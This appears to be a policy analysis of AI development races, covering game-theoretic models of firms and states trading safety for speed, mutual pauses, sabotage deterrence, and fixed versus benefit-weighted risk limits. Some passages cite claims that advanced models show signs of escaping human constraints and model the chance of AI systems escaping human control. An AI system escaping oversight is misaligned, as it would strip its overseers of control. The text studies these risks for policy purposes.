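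In the model of Jensen and colleagues, firms divide computing power between performance and safety. Cheaper computing makes a race between equals more dangerous only if improving performance increases the difficulty of safety faster than the extra computing can compensate. Making computing cheap enough for one firm alone can bring the risk as close to zero as desired, because that firm gets so far ahead that it can win without neglecting safety. A small subsidy can increase the risk, for instance by helping a lagging firm catch up. In these models, a large lead protects against the effects of a large prize better than good intentions do.

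Competition can also slow a launch. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a first-mover advantage can push firms to deploy too early, but that firms may also wait to learn from a rival's experiments. Waiting makes sense only if the other firms would survive the first firm's failure and could still enter the market. Firms should therefore be more willing to wait when an accident would be survivable than when they think the launch will decide the race.

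### Whether rich racers would stop

If utility is bounded, a race that makes everyone rich might end by itself. *Existential Risk and Growth in AI Races* (Currie, 2026), a draft bachelor's thesis, tests this by combining Jones's planner with the race model of Armstrong and colleagues. Two teams choose how long to run an AI that brings 10% annual growth and a 1% annual extinction risk. The team that starts ahead has to run its AI long enough that the other team would rather lose than take the extra risk of overtaking it. The loser gets a fixed share of the winner's consumption.

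The next table compares Jones's planner with a race in which the loser gets 70% and the leader is 1.8 years ahead. The results for logarithmic utility are Currie's, and those for a gamma of 2 follow from the formula in the thesis.

| Curvature (gamma) | Consumption when the planner stops | Planner's total risk | Consumption when the race stops | Total risk in the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 times today's | 33% | about 1 million times today's | 75% |
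| 2 | 1.6 times today's | 4% | 3.6 times today's | 12% |

The race ends in both cases because, as consumption grows, having 100% of it rather than 70% matters less, while the risk of dying on the way there stays the same. With bounded utility, the race ends much sooner, but the total risk is still almost three times the planner's. With logarithmic utility, a lead of about 3.6 years would remove the difference from the planner's risk, because the leader could stop where the planner would without fearing the other team. Faster growth also makes this race less intense, since it makes the loser richer too.

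This depends on the loser sharing in the growth. If the loser got only 10% of the winner's consumption, the total risk at a gamma of 2 would rise from 12% to 35%. If the loser stayed at today's income however rich the winner became, the race would never stop. Well-being has a ceiling at a gamma of 2, but the winner's utility would be close to 7 and the loser's would be 6, so the follower would always accept the 1.8% extra risk of overtaking.

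The racers may also want something other than wealth. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* proposes treating the leaders of AI companies as basically rational people who think that winning the race means deciding humanity's fate. That kind of control cannot be divided like income, and there can be only one first inventor of superintelligence, however rich everyone becomes. Even if there is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy fame or control, the gap between having it and watching a rival have it need not shrink as people get richer. Abraham and colleagues mention that Google's co-founder Sergey Brin pushed its AI staff to work 60-hour weeks to win the race. Brin has long had more money than he could spend, so he is unlikely to be motivated by consuming more himself.

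Rich founders have more to lose. If a founder's life improves enough to double D while the value of winning stays the same, the added risk in the earlier illustration falls from 30% to 18%. Wealth can therefore make founders somewhat more careful without ending the race, as long as winning brings something that money cannot replace.

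## Why states that fear losing the race accept more risk

A founder who loses the race to another company will still be rich and free, but many people who write about national security expect far worse for a country that loses. They think the first state to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) will gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate every rival. On this view, losing would itself be a catastrophe, and a state should accept more risk from AI to avoid it.

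If a state believes that losing the race would be a disaster, the basic rule implies that it should accept much more risk. Suppose a state values the present at 0, winning at 1 and extinction at −9. Without a rival, it would accept a risk of extinction of up to 10%. Suppose instead that a rival is certain to build a safe superintelligence unless this state gets there first. If losing is half as bad as extinction, the cutoff rises to 55%. If losing is just as bad as extinction, the state should accept any risk short of certain extinction. Winning is worth the same in all three cases, so the whole increase comes from the fear of losing.

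### How governments make the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who also co-wrote *Existential Risk and Growth*, made an influential early version of this argument in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He thought that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as American technology was against Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War, and he feared that a Chinese victory would entrench dictatorship. He also argued that a country well ahead can use some of its lead for safety research, while countries a couple of months apart have no time to spare. A lead improves safety only if the leader slows down at the critical moment and its earlier sprint has not made the rival sprint too.

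American officials have since adopted parts of the argument. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told commanders in a memorandum of 9 January 2026 that the dangers of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment" (*Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*, Department of War, 2026). It wants them to approach risk trade-offs "as if we were at war". The US Navy's AI strategy makes the same trade-off, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

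The memorandum is about how the armed forces use AI, not about building superintelligence. The department wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of their public release, and it sets up a board that can waive internal requirements every month. The memorandum compares two risks without estimating either, and it does not mention extinction. The department also expects military AI to remain a race "for the foreseeable future", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that whoever comes first wins permanently.

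Donald Trump has put the stakes more bluntly. On 13 September 2026, a day after Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, he told reporters that "whoever wins AI wins" and that winning would help to address the risks, as ABC News reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Two weeks later he refused to put "brakes" on AI because the United States was leading China "by a lot", according to *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026), an Al Jazeera report. By November, as the menu on the White House's *ICYMI* (2026) shows, the administration's website had "Lead the World in SI" at the head of its top priorities. (SI presumably stands for superintelligence.)

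These remarks are weak evidence of a willingness to accept risk, because Trump compared the warnings that everyone will die to "hoaxes" such as climate change. Someone who thinks the danger is imaginary will race even if he would accept very little risk. The memorandum is better evidence, because its author concedes that alignment is imperfect and wants to go ahead anyway.

Chinese official writing acknowledges the danger more openly. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), warns that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints. Qing Yuan writes that during an intelligence explosion, AI could develop goals that conflict with human expectations and even threaten human survival. The essay appeared in Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, whose editors kept that passage in a shorter version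 they published online eleven days later, *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026).

In the essay, Qing Yuan blames unnamed countries for imposing export controls and forming exclusive clubs, which Qing Yuan thinks have eroded the trust that great powers need to control military AI or assess risks together. Qing Yuan proposes starting with less sensitive matters, such as disaster relief and public health. Qing Yuan does not argue that China must win a race, but does not offer to slow Chinese development either, and describes AI as a strategic technology that is reshaping the international balance of power, which is also the American premise. A published essay cannot show what Chinese leaders would risk if they thought they were about to lose.

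### What makes one race more dangerous than another

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, model states that trade safety for performance as they introduce a dangerous military technology. They find that races are usually more dangerous when they are more decisive, meaning that a small lead in performance brings a larger chance of victory. Polborn finds much the same for firms.

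Armstrong and colleagues assumed the extreme case, in which any lead, however small, guarantees a win. In *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an earlier draft of the same work, Emery, Park and Trager (2022) explain what changes when luck also affects who wins. States that are behind win more often, which adds danger because they are less careful. But states also gain less from cutting corners, so they take more care. If rivals know each other's capabilities, the extra care outweighs the added danger, except between states that are nearly level. If they don't know, each state cannot rule out a close contest, so it keeps taking risks.

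The race is also more dangerous if the loser's AI can cause a disaster. Everyone's safety then depends partly on the states with the most reason to neglect it, and every state is tempted to let the others take the precautions.

A rival that is slightly behind may be the most dangerous. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that repeatedly decide whether to use a technology now or wait until they understand it better. A state that is far behind waits, because it would probably lose even if it cut corners. A bitter enemy that is only slightly behind gambles on a version it does not fully understand, because that is its only chance of winning. If it catches up, the risk falls. Between less hostile rivals, the risk is instead lower while one trails than when they are level. Greater hostility never makes the race safer in this model.

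This complicates the case for American limits on chip exports to China. The limits may discourage China from racing if they leave it far behind, but they may encourage the gamble that Stafford and colleagues describe if they leave it just behind a rival that it fears.

*The IAEA Solution* describes a pact in which the state that is behind gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards of first place are high, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the states is neither too large nor too small. Presumably the leader has little to offer if it is barely ahead and sees little to gain if it is far ahead. Trump expressed the confident leader's view in September when he said, "When you're leading, you don't open it up to each other."

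### When a mutual pause can hold

People often call the AI race a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The model of Abraham and colleagues has this structure when the prize gap is large enough. But they assume that exactly one of the two countries will certainly build artificial general intelligence, so the countries can agree to slow down but not to stop. They also give the loser a positive payoff, because it can adopt the winner's technology, which makes losing much milder than the defeat Aschenbrenner fears.

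If both countries can stop, the game may change. Let W be the value of winning, D the cost of doom and p the chance that a superintelligence causes it. While both states pause, each gets zero. A state that breaks the pause alone can expect

(1 − p) × W − p × D

which is negative whenever p is above W / (W + D). This is the same cutoff that a lone developer would have in a now-or-never choice, since a state whose rival has stopped is effectively alone. Above that threshold, neither state gains by cheating, and a pause can hold without any punishment for those who break it.

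| How bad doom is compared with winning | Risk above which a pause can hold | The same threshold if the prize is ten times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 91% |
| 9 times as bad | 10% | 53% |
| 99 times as bad | 1% | 9% |

Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both publicly put the chance of catastrophe at 10% or more. On those estimates, a pause would be stable if each state thought doom was more than nine times as bad as winning is good. A larger prize makes a pause harder to sustain because it raises the level of risk needed to deter states from racing. At a risk of 20%, two states that consider doom nine times as bad as winning is good would both keep to the pause. If they came to expect a prize ten times larger, both would break it.

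The increase is smaller if states that pause can still benefit from AI later. If a pause eventually leads to a safe AI worth S to each state, the threshold falls to (W − S) / (W + D). When each state would get half of the winner's prize, the threshold is 5% instead of 10%, and a tenfold larger prize raises it to 26% instead of 53%. If the prize grows tenfold but W still exceeds S by only 0.5, the threshold drops below 3%. A larger prize therefore endangers a pause mainly when states expect to miss out on it by pausing.

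The cost of losing does not appear in the threshold, because neither state loses while both pause. It matters once one state suspects the other of breaking the pause. If its rival is racing, a state does better to race too, so it is stable for both to race, just as it is stable for both to pause. Katzke and Futerman (2025), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers to cooperate, but only if the other does.

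A state's willingness to keep a pause when it suspects cheating depends heavily on how bad losing would be. The next table extends the calculation above, again with winning worth 1 and doom worth -9, and with an even chance of winning if both states race. Each figure is the highest probability of cheating by the rival at which a state would still keep the pause.

| Chance of doom | Losing costs nothing | Losing costs 1 | Losing is as bad as doom |
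|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 18% | 10% | 2% |
| 20% | 71% | 56% | 20% |
| 50% | 94% | 89% | 62% |

At a 20% chance of doom, a state that would not mind losing keeps the pause even if it thinks its rival is probably cheating. A state that considers defeat as bad as extinction abandons the pause once it puts the chance of cheating above 20%. Near the threshold, a 3% chance is enough for it to do so. A pause is therefore still possible under the national-security argument, but trust is much harder to establish, and even a pause that needs no punishment may need very good inspections.

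Katzke and Futerman doubt that any realistic commitment could change the payoffs when states think their survival is at stake. They think commitments don't need to, because the states already prefer cooperation and lack only the assurance that others will cooperate too. Ramsey (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Tan is more pessimistic about inspections, and finds that when states verify each other's research, the race slows during development but the final stage becomes less stable. A small, late violation could presumably decide the outcome before anyone could respond.

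This assumes that only the winner's AI can cause doom. If each superintelligence carries an independent 20% risk of doom, joining a race raises the total risk from 20% to 36%. A state that rates the harm of losing at 1 would then stay out even if its rival was certain to build one, while a state that considers losing as bad as doom would still join.

### Sabotage and war

A rival that expects to lose everything can also attack, rather than race or pause. Katzke and Futerman argue that the usual reason for racing also makes the race so dangerous, because if the first superintelligence brings lasting dominance, other powers have every reason to stop it before it is ready, by war if necessary.

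In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang base a policy on states' fear of losing the race. They expect states to respond to any bid for AI dominance with spying, then cyberattacks on the project and, as a last resort, strikes on its data centres. They call the resulting standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They oppose a crash programme modelled on the Manhattan Project.

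Even a modest chance of war can cancel the gain from racing. If the chance of doom is 5%, below the 10% threshold, breaking a pause would be worth 0.5 with no risk of war. If breaking it also brought a 10% chance of a war that ended the project and was half as bad as doom, the expected gain would be zero.

The threat of sabotage deters only if states can detect a project in time and disable it without starting the war they want to avoid. It may also push projects into hiding, which would make inspections harder. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China. In its basic model, cooperation brings the highest economic growth, but each side's dominant policy is to sabotage the other, which is a bleaker result than a stable standoff. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger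 and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States instead prepare for rivals' AI by becoming more resilient and developing ways to counter it. If a country can survive coming second, losing harms it less, and it can tolerate more doubt about what its rival is doing.

### Three in a million

The wartime atomic bomb project is a rare case in which someone who feared losing a race reportedly set a numerical limit on extinction risk. In 1942, as Stafford and colleagues recount, the physicist Edward Teller realised that an atomic bomb might ignite the hydrogen in the oceans or the nitrogen in the air. Arthur Compton, who had at first preferred accepting Nazi rule to taking any such risk, is said to have settled on a limit of about three in a million, above which he would have stopped the project.

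The figure comes from an article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959 after interviewing Compton. In her account, the physicists' calculations put the chance slightly below his limit. Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, later denied that anyone had calculated such a probability and insisted that the physics had ruled ignition out. Buck may have misunderstood Compton, or he may have put a rough number on his colleagues' confidence. In a 1946 report, Teller and two co-authors thought it unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but still wanted further work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental support. The report therefore doesn't fully support Buck's account or Bethe's.

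If Compton did set this limit, it was very strict. The world had about 2.3 billion people, so a three-in-a-million risk of killing them all amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths. The war killed about 27,000 people a day on average. Counting only people then alive, a bomb that ended the war a month early would have saved enough lives to justify a risk roughly 120 times higher. Under the basic rule, a limit of three in a million implies that destroying the world is over 300,000 times as bad as getting the bomb is good. In Aschenbrenner's argument, by contrast, defeat by a dictatorship is so terrible that avoiding it justifies a larger risk of extinction.

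But the physicists judged the danger to be within the limit, so nobody knows whether Compton would have stopped the project at four in a million. Emery and colleagues partly attribute the decision to press ahead to American uncertainty about Germany's progress, though Germany was in fact nowhere near a bomb. They also cite Daniel Ellsberg's observation that the project kept taking unnecessary risks after Germany's defeat was in sight. Fear of losing to Germany had started the race, but the project continued after Germany surrendered and carried out its first test ten weeks later, in July 1945.

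Compton's colleagues could at least calculate how much energy a burning atmosphere would gain and lose. AI developers have no comparable calculation, so a developer who adopted Compton's limit on risk could not show that a system met it.

### How decisive the American lead is

The strength of the national-security argument depends largely on what a lead is worth. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, found that Chinese models trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average from 2023 to 2025. The gap in computing power was much wider. About 75% of the AI supercomputer capacity that Epoch catalogued in early 2025 was in the United States, and 15% was in China.

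A fivefold advantage in computing had thus given the United States a lead of well under a year. Chinese developers could learn from published research and from the behaviour of American models, and they needed less computing power to repeat an advance than the leader had needed to make it. Trump's "by a lot" fairly describes the gap in computing but not the gap in models.

A seven-month lead might still be decisive. Aschenbrenner expects AI to take over AI research, after which progress could become so fast that a lead of a few months meant an enormous difference in capability. Computing power might then matter more than it has so far, because it would determine how many automated researchers a country could run. Past gaps between models are not a test of this, because people still did much of the research at the time.

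Better AI also does not directly give a country power over a nuclear-armed state, because the leader would have to be able to prevent that state from retaliating. Stafford and colleagues consider AI that could locate a rival's nuclear weapons or command systems, and they point out that the threatened state might fire its weapons in a crisis while it still could. A lead that was decisive in theory could therefore be most dangerous just before the leader was able to use it.

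A seven-month lead would not reduce the risk much either, unless safety research became very productive. Spending the entire lead on safety would lower a 20% risk to about 19% if the risk falls by 10% a year, and to 11% at Gan's much faster rate.

If the loser built similar AI within a year, as Chinese developers have done until now, it would go through a period of weakness and lose some trade and influence. In the pause model, that is closer to a loss of 1 than a loss of 9. With a 20% chance of doom, a state that saw defeat this way could keep to a pause until it thought its rival was more likely than not to be cheating.

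## Fixed risk limits versus limits weighed against benefits

Arthur Compton's reported limit of three in a million was a fixed limit, a maximum risk that does not depend on the benefits, so it would have been the same whether the bomb shortened the war by a day or by a year. Jones's and Bostrom's cutoffs rise with the prize, so a rule based on them would be a benefit-weighted limit. Regulators of aircraft, medicines and food have used both kinds for decades, and people who write rules for AI now disagree about which to copy. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces the idea of an intolerable AI risk to humanitarian law, arms control and the ethics of absolute constraints, which forbids some acts whatever they would achieve.

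### One product under four rules

Suppose a product has a 1-in-10,000 chance each year of causing an accident that kills 1,000 people, or 0.1 expected deaths a year. In one case the product saves 10 lives a year, and in another it saves 1,000.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) cites British limits for dangerous goods. For an accident that kills 1,000 people, a yearly chance above 1 in 10,000 is unacceptable, and 1 in a million is acceptable. The table uses 1 in a million as a fixed limit and 1 in 10,000 as a ceiling. The last two rows also require the lives saved to be at least 1,000 times the expected deaths. That factor is invented, but many people want extra caution about disasters that strike strangers.

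| Rule | Highest acceptable yearly chance if the product saves 10 lives | If it saves 1,000 lives | Verdict on the product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | 1 in a million | 1 in a million | Refused both times |
| Weighing, every life equal | 1 in 100 | Certainty | Allowed both times |
| Cautious weighing | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | Refused, then allowed |
| Cautious weighing under a ceiling | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Refused, then just allowed |

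The fixed limit gives up almost 10 lives a year in the first case and almost 1,000 in the second to avoid 0.1 expected deaths. Equal weighing avoids that loss, but in the second case it breaks even only when the product is certain to kill 1,000 people every year. Under cautious weighing, the verdict depends on the size of the benefit. Adding the ceiling changes neither verdict, but it would rule out even a slightly more dangerous version of the product, however many lives that version saved.

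### The case for a limit that stays put

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) write that "intolerable risks are absolute" and that no benefit could excuse failing to make reasonable efforts to avoid them.

One reason for a fixed limit is that the people who bear a risk often do not receive the benefit. The 1,000 people killed in the example need not be among those the product would have saved. Raman and colleagues note that damage a rich country could afford to repair may be a catastrophe for a poor one. Fischhoff objected to adding up gains across people for this reason. Under a fixed limit, the same maximum risk applies to everyone.

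Forecasts of benefits are also uncertain, and they tend to come from companies that want to sell the product. If a product would save 10 lives but the company forecast 100, cautious weighing would raise the acceptable risk from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000, which is just enough for approval. Under a fixed limit, the company would gain nothing by exaggerating. This is one reason Raman and colleagues do not want industry to set the limits. They cite a survey in which between 51% and 78% of AI experts agreed that third parties should set them.

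Koessler and colleagues warn, however, that companies may produce artificially low risk estimates to stay under a fixed limit. The company in the example would have to understate its risk a hundredfold, which would be hard for an aircraft manufacturer but much easier for an AI developer with no accident record to contradict its estimate. Raman and colleagues recommend a margin of safety. A regulator could, for instance, require the top of the estimated range, not just the average, to fall below the limit.

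The remaining argument for setting limits in advance is that the benefits look most vivid when a system is finished and waiting for release, which is also when a limit is supposed to stop a dangerous one. Koessler and colleagues argue that a limit set beforehand prevents motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, similarly warns in *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) that safety decisions become more ad hoc without predefined limits.

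The weak point in Raman and colleagues' position is that their "absolute" limit has no number. It needs one because nobody can reduce the chance of a catastrophe to exactly zero. Most of their proposed limits instead describe capabilities, such as a model being "substantially more useful" than existing sources for planning a biological attack. They also want regulators to weigh risks that are substantial but not intolerable against substantial benefits. So in practice they favour weighing risks against benefits up to a limit, which is closer to Koessler and colleagues' position than their language suggests.

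### The case for counting the benefits

Deaths that a product would have prevented are as real as deaths it causes, but they are harder to see because nobody can name the patients an unreleased system would have cured. Regulators are also less likely to be blamed for them. A limit set without counting these deaths can forbid a very good gamble, as the fixed limit does in the example.

Anyone who sets a risk limit above zero has already made a judgement about benefits, since there is no reason to accept risk from a useless technology. Koessler and colleagues would rather people made that judgement openly. They identify three decisions behind any limit: how to weigh harms against benefits, how far to count the cost of safety measures, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. They think larger benefits can justify a looser limit.

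They add in a footnote that benefits should count when people define a limit, but not when they apply it. After a public debate about what AI is worth, a government could set a maximum risk for any system. It would then hold every developer to that limit, with no exceptions for especially promising systems. This addresses much of the worry about self-interested forecasts and last-minute pressure, but it leaves open what the government should do if the expected prize later grows tenfold. If the government set the limit by weighing risks against benefits, there is a good argument for raising it. In Raman and colleagues' view, the intolerable level should stay the same.

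*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports on a meeting of experts at Oxford. The participants thought that risk managers should count the benefits lost by holding a system back, and they discussed whether large benefits could justify releasing even a high-risk system. But they found the benefits too poorly measured to compare with the risks. It is hard to predict how likely a particular system is to help cure cancer, or to say how much economic growth would make up for deaths in a terrorist attack. They therefore recommend concentrating on harm until measurement improves, and they want the public and governments, not companies, to decide how much risk is acceptable.

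Leaving the benefits out for now treats them as zero in every release decision. The risks, like the benefits, are poorly measured. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to express AI developers' limits as expected harm, which is the number of attacks times the chance of success times the damage per success. They produced illustrative figures for cyberattacks but found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number. Poor measurement is therefore a problem for fixed numerical limits as well as for weighing risks against benefits. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies use risk limits mainly to inform, but not determine, decisions about which capabilities should trigger extra precautions.

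### How other fields settled it

| Field | Test | Effect of a larger benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft certification | At most a 1-in-a-billion chance per flight hour of a failure that prevents safe flight and landing | None |
| US nuclear safety goals | Risk of prompt death from a reactor accident at most 0.1% of the risk from all other accidents | None |
| British "as low as reasonably practicable" test | Below a ceiling, take every precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate | Matters only if a precaution delays or reduces the benefit |
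| Medicines | Benefits must outweigh risks for the intended patients | Raises the acceptable risk |
| US Delaney clause | No food additive that causes cancer in people or animals | None |

Aviation regulators derived their limit from experience. Serious accidents once happened about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. Dividing that tenth among roughly 100 possible catastrophic failures gives a limit of one per billion flight hours for each. The calculation does not include the value of air travel. The Frontier Model Forum attributes the success of such limits to good data and well-understood ways of failing, neither of which exists for advanced AI.

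The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1986 safety goals amount to a maximum of about five prompt deaths a year per ten million people living near a plant. Because the goals are set as a fraction of the other risks people face, they become stricter as the rest of life becomes safer, which fits the argument that richer societies should accept less risk. Under a 1987 federal appeals court ruling, American nuclear law also has a fixed minimum standard, "adequate protection", which the commission must define without considering cost. The commission may consider cost only when it demands anything stricter.

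British law instead sets a maximum risk and allows costs to be weighed only below it. In the nuclear industry, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those limits, operators must reduce the risk until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth, a test that goes back to a 1949 court case about a coal mine. The test considers the cost of each precaution, not the value of the product. If an AI system's expected benefits grew tenfold, the developer's duty to guard it against theft would stay roughly the same because guarding it would cost about as much as before. But a year's delay might forfeit ten times as much benefit, so a larger prize would weaken the case for a pause while leaving most other precautions in place.

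Medicine goes furthest in adjusting risk to benefit. In 2006 American regulators let the multiple sclerosis drug natalizumab back on the market, with restrictions, even though about 1 in 1,000 patients had developed a brain infection that is often fatal. Seven years earlier, a rotavirus vaccine had left the market because it caused roughly one extra bowel obstruction per 10,000 infants. Rotavirus killed only a few dozen American children a year. In poor countries it killed hundreds of thousands, so the same vaccine could have saved far more children there than it harmed. But patients who take a drug are the ones who stand to benefit from it, and they can usually refuse it. Regulators can also reverse their decisions, as they did with natalizumab. (Koessler and colleagues describe a risk-benefit ratio used in shipping, which applies similar reasoning to a whole industry.)

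The Delaney clause, which Congress passed in 1958, banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals, however small the risk. In 1987 a federal court applied a matching clause for colourings to a dye whose estimated lifetime cancer risk was at most 1 in 19 billion. But fixed limits have not always held. In 1977 officials moved to ban the sweetener saccharin after studies linked it to cancer in rats. Dieters and people with diabetes protested, and Congress suspended the ban within months. Supporters of fixed limits say that a limit doesn't constrain anyone if it can be relaxed, but the saccharin case suggests that legislators may suspend a fixed limit when it threatens a benefit many people want.

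AI resembles medicine in its possible benefits and nuclear power in exposing people who never agreed to the risk. The risks under discussion are also much larger. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that in the AI Futures Project's scenario, the chance of catastrophe falls only from 75% to about 40% when outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. These numbers illustrate a model and are not estimates, but a cap that leaves a 40% risk would be far looser than a British ceiling of 1 in 10,000 a year.

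### Counting only the added risk

AI developers often assess marginal risk, the amount that a model adds to some baseline, rather than setting a fixed maximum or explicitly weighing benefits. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler et al., 2025) found that at least six companies' safety policies refer, explicitly or implicitly, to competitors' models as a baseline. If a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, a company may then weaken its own.

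There is a sensible argument for judging a model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that from models already available. A terrorist who can get help from one model may gain nothing from a second, so strict safeguards on the second could burden its users without protecting anyone. Marginal risk is also easier to measure than total risk. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) adds that a developer who kept to a baseline set in, say, 2023 could fall behind less careful rivals. The same reasoning applies in the race models, where a firm disregards any harm that a rival would cause anyway.

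The argument that a model adds little risk when a less protected one is already available works only if the two models' risks overlap. Williams and colleagues point out that a terrorist must know about the less protected model, be able to switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both. Accidents such as harmful medical advice increase with the number of users, so a second unsafe model adds new victims. If two models each have an independent 1% risk of escaping human control, the risk that at least one escapes is almost 2%.

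With larger independent risks, the rule becomes perverse, because each developer looks safer the more dangerous its rivals are. Suppose three developers each have an 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. This example is adapted from the discussion under the online post *marginal risk is bs*. Together they bring the risk to 99.2%. If one of them stopped, the risk would still be 96%, so each can say that it adds only about three percentage points, even though it would add 80 if it were working alone.

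Limits can also drift upward when each release becomes part of the next one's baseline. Suppose each new model is allowed to add up to a tenth of the existing risk, which starts at 0.1%. The total can reach about 1% after 24 releases and almost 10% after 48, even if every developer follows the rule. Raman and colleagues warn of this exponential growth. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether their baseline includes existing AI models, since each model can look safe while the total becomes unacceptable. A baseline without modern AI would at least make the earlier increases visible.

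The drift can also be sudden. Williams and colleagues describe how one company that abandons a safeguard could lead many others to do the same. They also note that Meta considers benefits when it decides how to release models below its critical threshold, which could lead it to choose weaker safeguards. Rivals who use Meta's models as a baseline could then weaken their own safeguards. A larger prize could therefore loosen limits across the industry even if only one company weighed benefits.

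Other industries seldom accept such reasoning. An airline could hardly persuade a regulator to relax safety rules by pointing out that a competitor had killed more passengers. Williams and colleagues also imagine a worker who develops a fatal cancer after working in five asbestos mines, when exposure in any two would have been enough to cause it. Each mine's owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but some courts would hold all of them liable.

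Comparing a new system with existing ones does not have to increase risk. A principle in European transport regulation requires each new system to be at least as safe as the current state of the art, so every improvement raises the standard for the next. AI developers' version can lower the standard because it lets them use the least careful rival as the baseline. Anterola and colleagues propose a common minimum standard, measured the same way for every company, with each free to be stricter. If an outside body could enforce it, a careless developer would no longer set the standard for everyone else.

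### When the loss is extinction

Weighing risks against benefits suits ordinary products partly because society survives the mistakes. If a regulator approved 10,000 products like the one in the example, each saving 10 lives a year, it could expect one accident a year with 1,000 deaths, against 100,000 lives saved. But repeated gambles with extinction, like Häggström's 2% per release, would almost certainly end up killing everyone, including the people saved by earlier releases. A limit on extinction risk therefore has to cover the total risk from all developers and all releases.

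Existing limits give wildly different answers when someone extends them this far. A yearly extinction risk of 1 in a million would meet the British standard for a broadly acceptable risk to each individual, yet it amounts to about 8,000 expected deaths a year. The dangerous-goods ceiling in the example allows only 0.1 expected deaths a year. Applied to the whole world's population, that would mean a yearly extinction risk of about 1 in 80 billion, which no developer could ever demonstrate. (British regulators designed that limit for far smaller accidents, and a technology that served the whole world might deserve a larger allowance.)

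Giving extinction infinite weight would not help, because every option, including doing nothing, carries some risk of it. Weighing risks against benefits is most persuasive when AI would protect people from other catastrophes. A fixed limit of 0.1% would forbid a system that added a 1% risk of extinction but removed a 3% risk from pandemics and war, though someone would still have to show that the system removed that risk.

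Weighing extinction against wealth or longer lives is much harder, because the answer depends on how bad extinction is, which can't be measured. People can get almost any limit they want by choosing how many times worse extinction is than Jones or Bostrom assumes.

A fixed ceiling on risk requires less agreement about how bad extinction is. In Jones's case with faster growth and halved mortality, everyone who thinks extinction is at least 41 times as bad as he assumes could support a maximum of 1%, even if they disagreed about how much worse than that it is. But the prospect of a larger prize could reduce the number of people willing to defend the same ceiling. With Bostrom's 1,400-year lives, a 1% ceiling would satisfy only people who think extinction is at least 3,400 times as bad as his formula assumes.

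## Evidence on how wealth and stakes change people's appetite for risk

Loggers, roofers and miners earn more than people with similar skills in safer jobs. Economists use the difference in pay to estimate the value of a statistical life, which is the rate at which people trade money against their risk of death (Kniesner and Viscusi, 2019, *The value of a statistical life*). If 10,000 workers each want an extra $1,000 a year to accept an extra 1-in-10,000 chance of dying that year, the value of a statistical life is the $10 million they together receive for one expected death. American estimates are close to this figure, and Jones uses that figure to value a year of life at six years of consumption. If richer people demand much more money to accept the same danger, that supports his conclusion that wealth should make a society more cautious about AI.

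### How the value of life rises with income

The income elasticity of the value of life is the percentage by which that value rises when income rises by 1%. Estimates are generally positive, so richer people require more money to accept the same danger. But the prize in models of AI is usually a percentage, such as 10% growth a year, and the same percentage gives richer people more money.

Suppose the elasticity is 0.55 and a worker's income doubles from $40,000 to $80,000. The value of the worker's life rises by 46%, to $14.6 million. For $1,000, the worker would now accept an extra risk of death of only 0.7 in 10,000, down from 1 in 10,000. But a 2.5% raise, which used to be $1,000, is now $2,000, and the worker would accept a risk of about 1.4 in 10,000 for it. The higher income therefore makes the worker accept less risk for a fixed sum but more for a fixed percentage of income. Richer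 people accept less risk in both cases only if the elasticity is above 1.

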